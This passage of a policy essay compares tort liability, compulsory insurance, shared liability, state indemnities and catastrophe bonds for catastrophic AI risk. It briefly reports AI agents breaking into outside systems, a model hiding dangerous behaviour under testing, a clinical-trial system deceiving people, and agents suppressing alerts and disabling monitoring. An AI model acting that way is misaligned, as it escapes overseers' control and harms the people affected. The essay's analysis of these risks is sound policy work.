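Under the proposal, if a jury in a case over the attack on Hugging Face found that OpenAI's test had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, it could award at least $500 million, far more than the attack's direct damage is likely to justify. The prospect of such an award would also give a victim a strong reason to sue a company it might prefer not to offend. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety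 fund.

### Disasters without warning and awards nobody can pay

The table shows the damages needed to charge the developer for the same $1 billion expected loss if the smaller accident became less likely. The figures exclude compensation for the accident itself and assume that the developer has $100 billion of assets.

| Chance of a payable accident | Punitive damages needed | Most the developer could pay | Its expected payment |
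|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| None | No amount is enough | $0 | $0 |

The proposal therefore fails for a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage. Weil accepts this, but he expects many dangerous systems to give some warning, perhaps because they pursue a narrow goal or try to seize resources before they are capable enough to succeed. He also points out that the rule can work without any accidents, provided developers expect to pay if one happens.

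The agent incidents of 2026 partly support him, since several developers' models broke into outside systems without causing a catastrophe. But the incidents show only that some dangerous behaviour comes with warnings. A more capable model might recognise a test and hide the same behaviour.

A developer's limited assets can weaken punitive damages even when warning accidents are likely. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. If the chance of an earlier accident is 1 in 10, the punitive award would have to be $800 billion to make the developer bear that expected loss, and a developer with $100 billion could pay only an eighth of it. Weil wants a developer facing odds like these to wait for better safety methods, but the damages might not be large enough to make it wait.

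### Juries, hidden accidents and the Constitution

To set the award, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other technical cases. The jury would have to decide what the developer should have believed about this system when releasing it, not how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity. The way the system failed would provide some evidence. Weil argues that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, with less information.

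He also thinks it is acceptable for individual juries to be wrong, as long as their errors cancel out on average. That works for awards the developer can pay, but not for larger ones. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and juries award nothing half the time and $200 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion would pay only $50 billion on average.

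The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of danger signs and a fixed formula that raises damages for each sign present. Weil objects that the signs are often matters of degree and do not all deserve the same weight. A legislature could adopt a better formula, but Weil doesn't think anyone has one that is both accurate and easy to apply.

Large awards could also lead developers to prevent the accidents that reach court without preventing disasters. In the $10 trillion example, a developer that halved the chance of the small accident would save an expected $500 million even if the chance of disaster stayed the same. The maker of the clinical-trial system might stop it from recruiting patients without correcting its tendency to deceive people. Weil would therefore award the most in cases where preventing the small accident would also have made a disaster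 less likely. But a court would have to understand the cause of the failure well enough to identify those cases.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence rules may discourage companies from investigating or recording a model's risks, because victims could use the records against them. They suggest requiring such investigations, treating them as evidence of care, or using strict liability for some risks. Strict liability would reduce the disincentive where ordinary compensation is at stake, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Under Weil's proposal, however, a report estimating the chance of catastrophe could still add billions of dollars to an award.

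Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calling liability "actively perverse" in some respects. He notes that society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. A duty to investigate, with outside experts checking the results, therefore seems necessary for Weil's proposal to work well.

Current law would also block most of the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding them, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. At nine times, the participants in Weil's clinical trial could receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of his proposed $2 billion. In 1993, though, the court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages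 on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

Weil doesn't expect judges to make the changes. The prominent scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago for using punitive damages to correct weak incentives, but courts did not adopt their approach. A state legislature could instead drop the recklessness requirement. Weil thinks this might also ease the constitutional problem, because a statute would give developers fair notice of what they could owe.

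### Whether courts or regulators should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should fill gaps until regulators act and support regulators afterwards. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that leave the law unclear. Victims of an AI-assisted bank fraud may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may harm millions of people without giving any of them a strong claim. The developers that most underestimate the danger may also worry least about future lawsuits, whereas a safety rule binds them whatever they believe.

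Liability lets courts judge each case after the harm has happened, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of damages makes developers more likely to obey. A company that follows every rule can usually still lose a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to do more than the rules require.

Weil would put liability first. A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them, but a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody has discovered. He thinks regulation is good for spreading established practices, but that developers would adopt many of them anyway if they faced full liability. He wants legislatures to announce the liability rules in advance to answer the objection that courts are slow.

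But Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps. A developer may lack the means to stop a foreign government from stealing its model. Victims may be unable to collect from a foreign company that has few assets in their country, and government-owned laboratories may have immunity. He also imagines a case in which Meta releases a model whose methods help Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a dangerous system. Meta would have contributed to any resulting harm, but courts would be unlikely to make it pay.

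The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want legislation and neither wants regulation to shield companies from lawsuits automatically. Rules work better when officials already know a useful precaution, such as isolating cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face attack. Weil's argument is strongest when the best precaution is still unknown, but much weaker for disasters that come without warning or cost more than developers can pay, which are the main reason for seeking a new policy.

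### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a judgment-proof developer pay for its risks before any accident. If the developer had to insure against the whole $1 trillion disaster in the earlier example, its premium would include the full expected loss, so it could no longer avoid most of the cost by going bankrupt.

Insurance depends on liability law because an insurer pays what its customer legally owes. It can therefore charge very little for harm that courts will never make the customer pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticise the report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

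Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only after buying insurance for that amount or persuading investors to supply the capital. A cautious outsider would therefore be involved even if the developer's managers thought the model was safe. Compensation would deal with harms up to the amount the developer could insure, say $100 billion, and punitive damages would charge for the risk of anything larger.

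Punitive damages and compulsory insurance might be hard to combine because some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages for their customers. Unless legislators change that, the developer would still be judgment-proof for the awards meant to solve the problem.

The larger difficulty is insurers' limited capacity. Weil understands that the largest policies currently cover about $10 billion, half of Trout's estimate. The annual premium for full cover of the $1 trillion disaster would exceed the developer's total assets, so a legislature that required full cover would in effect ban the developer's product. If it required only as much cover as insurers can sell, most of the disaster would remain unpriced.

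### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout argues that a smaller policy can still improve safety if the insurer specialises in catastrophes. He compares two possible mandates.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including frequent small ones | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
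| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer use its own captive? | Yes | No |
| Minimum credit rating for the insurer | None | For example, an A from the rating agency AM Best |

Trout expects insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate. Some would charge too little to win business and collect data, and few would spend much studying disasters they could exclude from coverage. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would have little reason to challenge their owners' decisions.

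The narrow mandate would have the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer the cover. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well below $2 billion of cover. He wants legislators to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

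In a mutual, a careless developer would cost its rivals money. If five equal members funded a $2 billion payout without outside help, the developer responsible would contribute $400 million and the other four would contribute $1.6 billion between them. The other members would therefore have a reason to inspect that developer beforehand, and they would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would. Trout suggests that developers could lend the mutual their engineers, and notes that most of the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

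A single specialist insurer could also keep more of the benefit from its safety research, because competitors couldn't copy its methods and take its customers. But Trout warns that under negligence law, a monopoly could resist stricter standards, since better industry practice would make it easier for courts to find its customers careless. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

The premium alone would do little to prevent a very large disaster. With a 1% annual chance of a claim, $2 billion of cover has an expected cost of $20 million a year. The $3 billion safety measure from the earlier example would reduce that by only $10 million. Even a premium of 10% of the limit would be $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's sales. The mandate would therefore have to prevent disasters mainly through the insurer's inspections and conditions.

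Trout thinks developers' precautions would increase little once the possible loss was large enough, so a higher insurance limit might add little. If he is wrong, a $2 billion policy would do almost nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem. His commercial interest in a mandate is less of a concern here, because the monopoly he recommends might take business from his employer.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

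Regulation by insurance has long had supporters. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators generally have no informational advantage and do not earn more for doing their job well. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges its customers. American officials hoped insurance could play a similar role in cybersecurity, and in 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance.

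*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance largely failed to improve customers' security as hoped. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers set premiums mainly by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

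Cyber insurers also had reasons not to learn more about their customers' security. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how brokers and customers pressed them to keep assessments quick and unobtrusive. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the information in court. Insurance could therefore reduce a customer's legal costs without making its computers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same problems and want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will struggle too.

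Others take a more favourable view of the same history. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, nervous cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also emphasises that an insurer can require a precaution even if it can't calculate the right discount for it. A premium based on revenue still makes a developer pay more for releasing its models widely, which would discourage some excessive activity but give the developer no reason to make each model safer.

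Some of the failures of cyber insurance arose because insurers had thousands of customers and faced strong competition. An insurer with five customers, each paying up to $200 million a year, could afford to test every model and keep inspectors at each company. The cyber comparison is therefore stronger evidence against Trout's broad mandate than against his narrow one. But with few customers and rare disasters, even a specialist insurer would have almost no claims from which to learn whether its policy conditions worked.

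In earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, which Trout discusses, Schwarcz doubted regulation by insurance more generally. An insurer's safety requirements may only offset the moral hazard that its own cover creates. Competition weakens even this effort, because an insurer that pays to make a factory safer may lose the customer to a rival that offers a lower premium for the reduced risk. Trout accepts that insurance can make policyholders less careful, but thinks a compulsory policy from a specialist mutual insurer could do more good than harm, because developers already take too little care.

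### Sharing the unpaid bill

Friedman's shared residual liability would use the law to create something like a much larger mutual. If a frontier developer caused a disaster it could not pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman bases the idea on the state associations through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula that includes the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks according to measures of risk. These inputs are easy to check, but they measure a company's size better than how careful it is. Two developers of equal size would pay the same under such a formula even if one tested its models far more thoroughly.

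Suppose the developer in the earlier example causes the $1 trillion disaster and pays its $100 billion, leaving four rivals to pay the other $900 billion. The table shows what each rival would owe under hypothetical shares, and how much the $3 billion safety measure would reduce that rival's expected payment by halving the 1% chance of disaster. The figures apply only if all four rivals can pay.

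| Rival | Share | Bill after the disaster | Expected saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $360 billion | $1.8 billion |
| B | 30% | $270 billion | $1.35 billion |
| C | 20% | $180 billion | $0.9 billion |
| D | 10% | $90 billion | $0.45 billion |
| All four | 100% | $900 billion | $4.5 billion |

The rivals would gain collectively by paying for the measure themselves, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. A and B could only just justify splitting the cost, and C and D would then save $1.35 billion without contributing. The same free-riding could weaken monitoring, because every developer would benefit if one of them sent inspectors to a careless rival.

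Friedman expects developers to overcome this by agreeing on safety practices, independent audits and shared research. Under shared liability, a company would have more reason to give away a safety discovery, because preventing a rival's disaster would also protect the company itself. Developers could also form mutual insurers that offered better cover to members with stronger safeguards. Large law firms already insure one another this way while competing for clients.

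Such cooperation could conflict with antitrust law. Rivals that discuss how much testing a model needs could also agree to delay releases, keep prices high or impose costs that a new competitor couldn't afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass the usual legal test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Somebody would still have to watch for agreements that used safety as an excuse to limit competition.

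A developer might also take more risks if its rivals would pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the developer spend all its own money first. This could destroy a company whose safety work others needed, so he also considers earlier payments that the developer would have to repay as a loan. He argues that rivals worried about recklessness would watch one another more closely. But they could do little about a new or foreign developer that refused them access unless the law gave them a right to inspect it.

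Shared liability would raise, but not remove, the limit on what developers could pay. Five developers with $100 billion each could together pay half the cost of a $1 trillion disaster and about 3% of the cost of a $16 trillion one. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme needs effective liability rules, because rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable.

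### Bills in legislatures

Legislatures have considered stricter liability more often than the other ideas, but have mostly abandoned it. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's vetoed 2024 bill focused on liability, while SB 53 concentrates on transparency. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal right to bring product liability claims against AI companies, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

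Rhode Island came closer to Weil's approach. A bill that he publicly supported died in committee in June 2025 (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025). Legislators tried again in February 2026 with *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), which would have made developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified that this was unprecedented and would make the state an outlier (Gilrein, 2026). That bill also failed (Castro, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*, 2026).

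The 2026 bill did not include compulsory insurance, shared liability or punitive damages for near misses. It also excluded harm that a user intended, so its strict liability would not have applied to a developer whose model helped a terrorist build a weapon. A developer that proved its model had met the standard of care expected of a human would have had a complete defence, even against claims under existing law. This could have left some victims with fewer rights than they have now.

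## Government backstops and tradeable catastrophe risk

Developers and insurers can't pay for the largest AI disasters, but governments and the bond market have much more money. Some reformers therefore want governments to promise compensation in return for a fee, and others want bond investors to put up money in advance. The usual model for the government promise is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed compensation for American nuclear accidents since 1957.

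### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, electricity companies and reactor makers did not want to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited their liability and guaranteed some compensation for the public. At first, private insurers covered $60 million per accident and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975, Congress made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, and by 1982 their contributions had replaced the government's money for large reactors. Congress extended the Act in 2024, and it can now cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

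The table gives the current amounts, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for an annual premium | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after an accident | $15 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
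| Surcharge | The same owners | $750 million ($7.9 million per reactor) |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability for an accident therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) gives an earlier limit of $13.4 billion, which explains the lower figures in some papers on AI. Owners don't have to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting all the money could take nearly seven years. The Act doesn't specify where further compensation would come from. For a large reactor, the government commits only to having Congress consider the matter, which is weaker than its promise to terrorism insurers.

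The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They also replaced lost wages and settled a class action. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No accident has cost enough to reach the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

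### Safer plants or cheaper insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that nuclear insurance has made plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to the owners. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body the industry founded after Three Mile Island. The institute once got a utility's two most senior executives dismissed by telling the company's board and the government that the executives had ignored warnings.

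Much of this has only a loose connection to the Price-Anderson Act, which had been in force for 22 years at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the Act, requires the mutual's insurance for cleaning up a damaged plant. Owners also have a strong reason to protect the reactor itself, since the cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received.

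The shared layer gives owners little extra reason to be careful. If a reactor caused $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay 1% of the cost of its own accident. The fee for the government's indemnity (its promise to pay a plant's damages) also gave owners little reason to be careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could reduce it only by choosing a smaller design.

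Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because owners do not pay for damage above it. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, since each reactor would bring in its own shared layer. Taxpayers or victims would bear at least $42 billion of the damage. If a site had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy would be worth $420,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $4.2 million, nearly three times the average site's insurance premium.

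Trout replies that bankruptcy limits a company's liability anyway. A limit well above what one owner could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, gives victims more than ordinary law would. This argument is good on compensation, but a company that pays 1% of the cost of its accident has less reason to prevent it than one that would have to pay until it went bankrupt. Trout and colleagues also note that the system has earned the government a modest profit, but a guarantee against a rare disaster will usually look profitable until the disaster happens.

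### A state indemnity for AI developers

Trout proposed a similar promise for AI in 2024. Anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. If the model caused a covered disaster, the government would compensate the victims. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and take the probabilities from an annual survey of experts.

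A fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 billion for a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The table compares ways of charging the developer from the earlier examples, which has $100 billion in assets and could halve the risk by spending $3 billion. It assumes that an indemnified developer pays nothing after a disaster.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to developer | Cost after halving the risk | Saving |
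|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Indemnity, fee based on risk | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Indemnity, fee based on computing power | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| Free indemnity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer would take the precaution only if reducing the risk also reduced the fee. A fixed fee could discourage the developer from training the model at all, but once the developer had paid, it would have less reason to be careful than under ordinary liability.

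Trout suggests using the revenue to support safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to projects that attract many contributors. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $20 million, for a total of $25 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $5 million. This would reward developers for paying for research that also helps their rivals, although they might secretly agree to support one another's projects to collect more public money.

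### Paying experts with the Bayesian truth serum

The survey has an obvious difficulty, which is that nobody can mark the experts' answers by waiting to see whether civilisation collapses. Trout would instead pay experts using the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of the score is:

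information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the log term is positive if an answer is more common than the experts predicted and negative if less common. Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that a model will cause a $1 trillion disaster.

| Estimate | Experts who gave it | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
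| 0.1% | 55% | 70% | −0.24 |
| 1% | 35% | 20% | +0.56 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Experts also lose points for inaccurate predictions. An expert whose predictions matched the averages in the table would lose about 0.06 points. They would finish with 0.50 points after answering 1%, or −0.30 after answering 0.1%. At $10,000 a point, the first answer would earn them $5,000 and the second would lose them $3,000, even though the second was more popular.

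The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the chance is 1% will usually expect more colleagues to say 1% than an expert who believes it is 0.1% would. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than people predict on average, so answering honestly gives her the best expected score. This works only if she expects most others to answer honestly, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

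The Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if every expert sincerely believed the same mistaken argument, the survey would produce a mistaken fee. Officials would also have to decide how to combine the answers. In the example, the fee would be $1 billion using the median estimate of 0.1%, $14 billion using the average of 1.4%, and $10 billion using the most surprisingly common answer of 1%.

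A developer would also gain far more from a low fee than from a good score. If it were one of the 100 respondents and changed its answer from 10% to 0.1%, the average would fall by about 0.1 percentage points and its fee by about $1 billion. Trout's better solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, but the developer might then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also reward whistleblowers and fine developers that coordinate their answers. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

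### Whether the fee would become a subsidy

The fee would be hard to set even if everyone were honest. The groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 sincerely disagreed about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of more than 100. Trout's method could show that experts hold these views, but not which group was right.

Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Such a fee would be easy to administer, but it could repeat the problem with nuclear fees. Two developers might train equally large models and pay the same amount even if only one had taken the $3 billion precaution. To distinguish between them, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and independent experts would need enough access to judge those safeguards.

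Congress might also struggle to charge the full amount. A fee of $10 billion would be at least a quarter of Anthropic's recent annual sales. If lobbying reduced it to $500 million, taxpayers would provide $9.5 billion of free protection for each training run. Trout wants the programme to expire or to transfer more responsibility to developers over time. But Congress also gave the nuclear and terrorism programmes expiry dates and has repeatedly extended both.

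An underpriced indemnity could still compensate victims better than the present system. Trout argues that the government should create one because it can't convincingly promise not to help after a disaster, so taxpayers already bear much of the risk without being paid for it. Charging developers even part of the expected loss would improve on that, provided the indemnity did not make them much less careful.

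### A layered backstop

In 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed spreading the cost of an AI disaster across several layers. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual jointly owned by frontier developers. Catastrophe bonds could add some investors' money, and the government would cover the rest. They do not say how large each layer should be. The table shows one possible division of a $1 trillion loss, using Trout's estimate of insurers' capacity, a shared layer as large as the nuclear industry's, and the largest AI catastrophe bond market that supporters expect in the next few years.

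| Layer | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $20 billion | 2% |
| Developers' mutual | $15 billion | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe bonds | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Government | $960 billion | 96% |

Five developers would each owe $3 billion for the mutual's layer, whereas reactor owners in the nuclear system owe at most $166 million per reactor. The developers could pay more, but a much larger bill might bankrupt companies that had done nothing wrong.

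The private layers would cover only 4% of the loss, but they would give developers and insurers a reason to inspect one another. The government could charge a premium for its backstop and require security measures and transparency in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, which no private tester could produce. The backstop's effect on safety would depend mostly on these terms, because a free government layer would leave 96% of the disaster's cost unpriced.

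Nuclear power is also an imperfect model. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes it as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. A radioactive release comes from a particular plant, whereas Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and the answer would determine whether any layer has to pay. The nuclear system also shares costs among 95 existing reactors, while a new AI company could cause a disaster before contributing anything.

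### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Investors in catastrophe bonds provide the money before a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sponsor such bonds for AI. Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year, the investors receive a coupon of, say, $12 million from the developer, plus the interest on the collateral. If no disaster occurs before the bond expires, they get their money back. If an event meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, the company pays some or all of the collateral towards the damage.

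The main advantage of a catastrophe bond over an unfunded promise is that the money is available even if the developer goes bankrupt. Catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must set aside a dollar for every dollar of cover, while an insurer can support many independent policies with the same capital. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

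*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no market for AI catastrophe bonds existed in June 2026 and attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger based on measurable events. Catastrophe bonds in general are well established, with $65.5 billion outstanding in mid-2026, according to *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026).

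AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons of 10–14%, they could initially buy $350–500 million of cover between them, and that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even if every catastrophe bond in the world covered AI, the collateral would pay for less than 7% of a $1 trillion disaster.

AI Frontiers would encourage safety by linking each developer's coupon to an independent index of its precautions. But as with a small insurance policy, the possible saving is too small to justify the $3 billion safety measure. Even if the market reached $5 billion, each developer might pay $120 million a year for $1 billion of cover, so halving the coupon would save it only $60 million a year. Developers might take the index more seriously if customers or regulators also used it.

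A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", focuses on the unpredictable behaviour of current systems. Each developer would choose its own trigger, auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and the collateral would go directly to victims. In the proposal's economic model, investors accept a lower return when a system seems more beneficial on average or, in normal cases, more predictable. A developer would therefore save money by managing risks well and disclosing more about them.

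Letting developers choose the trigger is a problem because a narrow trigger would hurt future victims, who have no say in the sale. Investors have good reason to dislike vague wording, but a narrow trigger makes them less likely to lose their money, so they should accept a lower return rather than demand a higher one, as supporters expect. A regulator would probably have to set minimum terms.

### What the coupon would reveal

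A traded bond could give insurers and regulators an estimate of risk that changes with the news. The simplest calculation is:

implied annual probability = coupon above the safe interest rate ÷ share of their money that investors would lose

A 12% coupon implies a 12% chance that the trigger will occur within a year if investors would lose everything, or a 24% chance if they would lose half.

This calculation assumes that investors charge only the expected loss. In practice, they also want a risk premium. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and calculates the coupon as:

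coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

A catastrophe bond with an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 5 pays a coupon of 2% + (5 × 2%), or 12%. Anyone who treated the whole coupon as a probability would overstate the risk sixfold. According to AI Frontiers, past catastrophe bonds had risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5. At a multiple of 2, the same 12% coupon would reflect an expected loss of 4%, so the coupon alone doesn't show whether the expected loss is 2% or 4%.

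Investors in AI catastrophe bonds might demand an especially high premium because the bonds, like one that fails only in a depression, would probably lose money when investors most needed it. They would want a still higher premium because the 2% figure is uncertain (AI Frontiers assumed it) and because an unfamiliar bond would be hard to sell.

The price would also be a poor measure of a disaster's potential size, because investors in a $100 million bond with a $1 billion trigger lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they distrusted the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

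### Disputed triggers, sabotage and concealment

A trigger based on court awards would measure legal damages accurately, but victims might wait years to be paid. A parametric trigger, which depends on a measurable event, would be quicker. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. A bond with that trigger might have paid out in full after the attack on Hugging Face, even though the damage was modest, and paid nothing after a more harmful attack that used fewer resources. This mismatch between losses and payments is called basis risk. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) weighs it against the transparency of different triggers. The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed largely because their trigger released the money too late.

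AI Frontiers also considers a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry, which would avoid arguments about which company was responsible. But a careful developer's bond could then pay for a rival's accident. As a compromise, AI Frontiers suggests moving the collateral into escrow after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirms who is liable.

All-or-nothing payments make disputes worse. If a bond pays $100 million once losses reach $1 billion, the developer has a strong reason to find one more dollar of damage, and investors have a strong reason to contest it. Medina and Wei show that, under several risk measures, the best design for a sponsor instead pays a dollar for each dollar of loss above the starting point until the money runs out. A $1.05 billion loss would then release $50 million. Recent World Bank bonds for Mexico and Chile use gradual payments, but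 no payment formula can determine whether an AI system caused the loss.

Sabotage is also a greater danger for AI catastrophe bonds than for bonds that cover natural disasters. A criminal could bet against AI shares and then use a stolen model to cause a disaster, whereas nobody can create a hurricane for profit. Excluding deliberate attacks from the bond would reduce this risk, but it would also exclude some of the disasters that people most want to cover.

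Developers may hide warning signs under either system, because a near miss could raise a bond's coupon or persuade experts to recommend a higher government fee. Compulsory reporting would help only if the developer had reliable records, and OpenAI has found that its AI agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Both systems therefore need inspectors who can examine a developer's computers instead of relying on its reports.

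### Market crashes and extinction

Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little effect on other investments. Catastrophe bonds for AI would lack this advantage. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so a disaster that triggered the bonds would probably also lower the value of investors' shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but someone else would then bear those losses.

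A government would also have less tax revenue after a crash, but it can borrow and spread the cost over decades. This makes it better suited to large losses than a bond with a fixed amount of collateral. A $1 trillion payment would be about a fifth of the US government's annual revenue, but a $16 trillion payment would exceed half the country's annual output. The government might be unable to borrow that much, or inflation might make the money it paid out worth much less.

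Investors could use AI catastrophe bonds to price accidents costing hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars, if the trigger were clear enough for strangers to agree on whether it had been met. A state indemnity could cover much larger disasters, as long as the government could still tax and borrow afterward. The fee for the indemnity would be a less reliable measure of risk, though, because it would be based on experts' opinions rather than on prices set by investors with their own money at stake.

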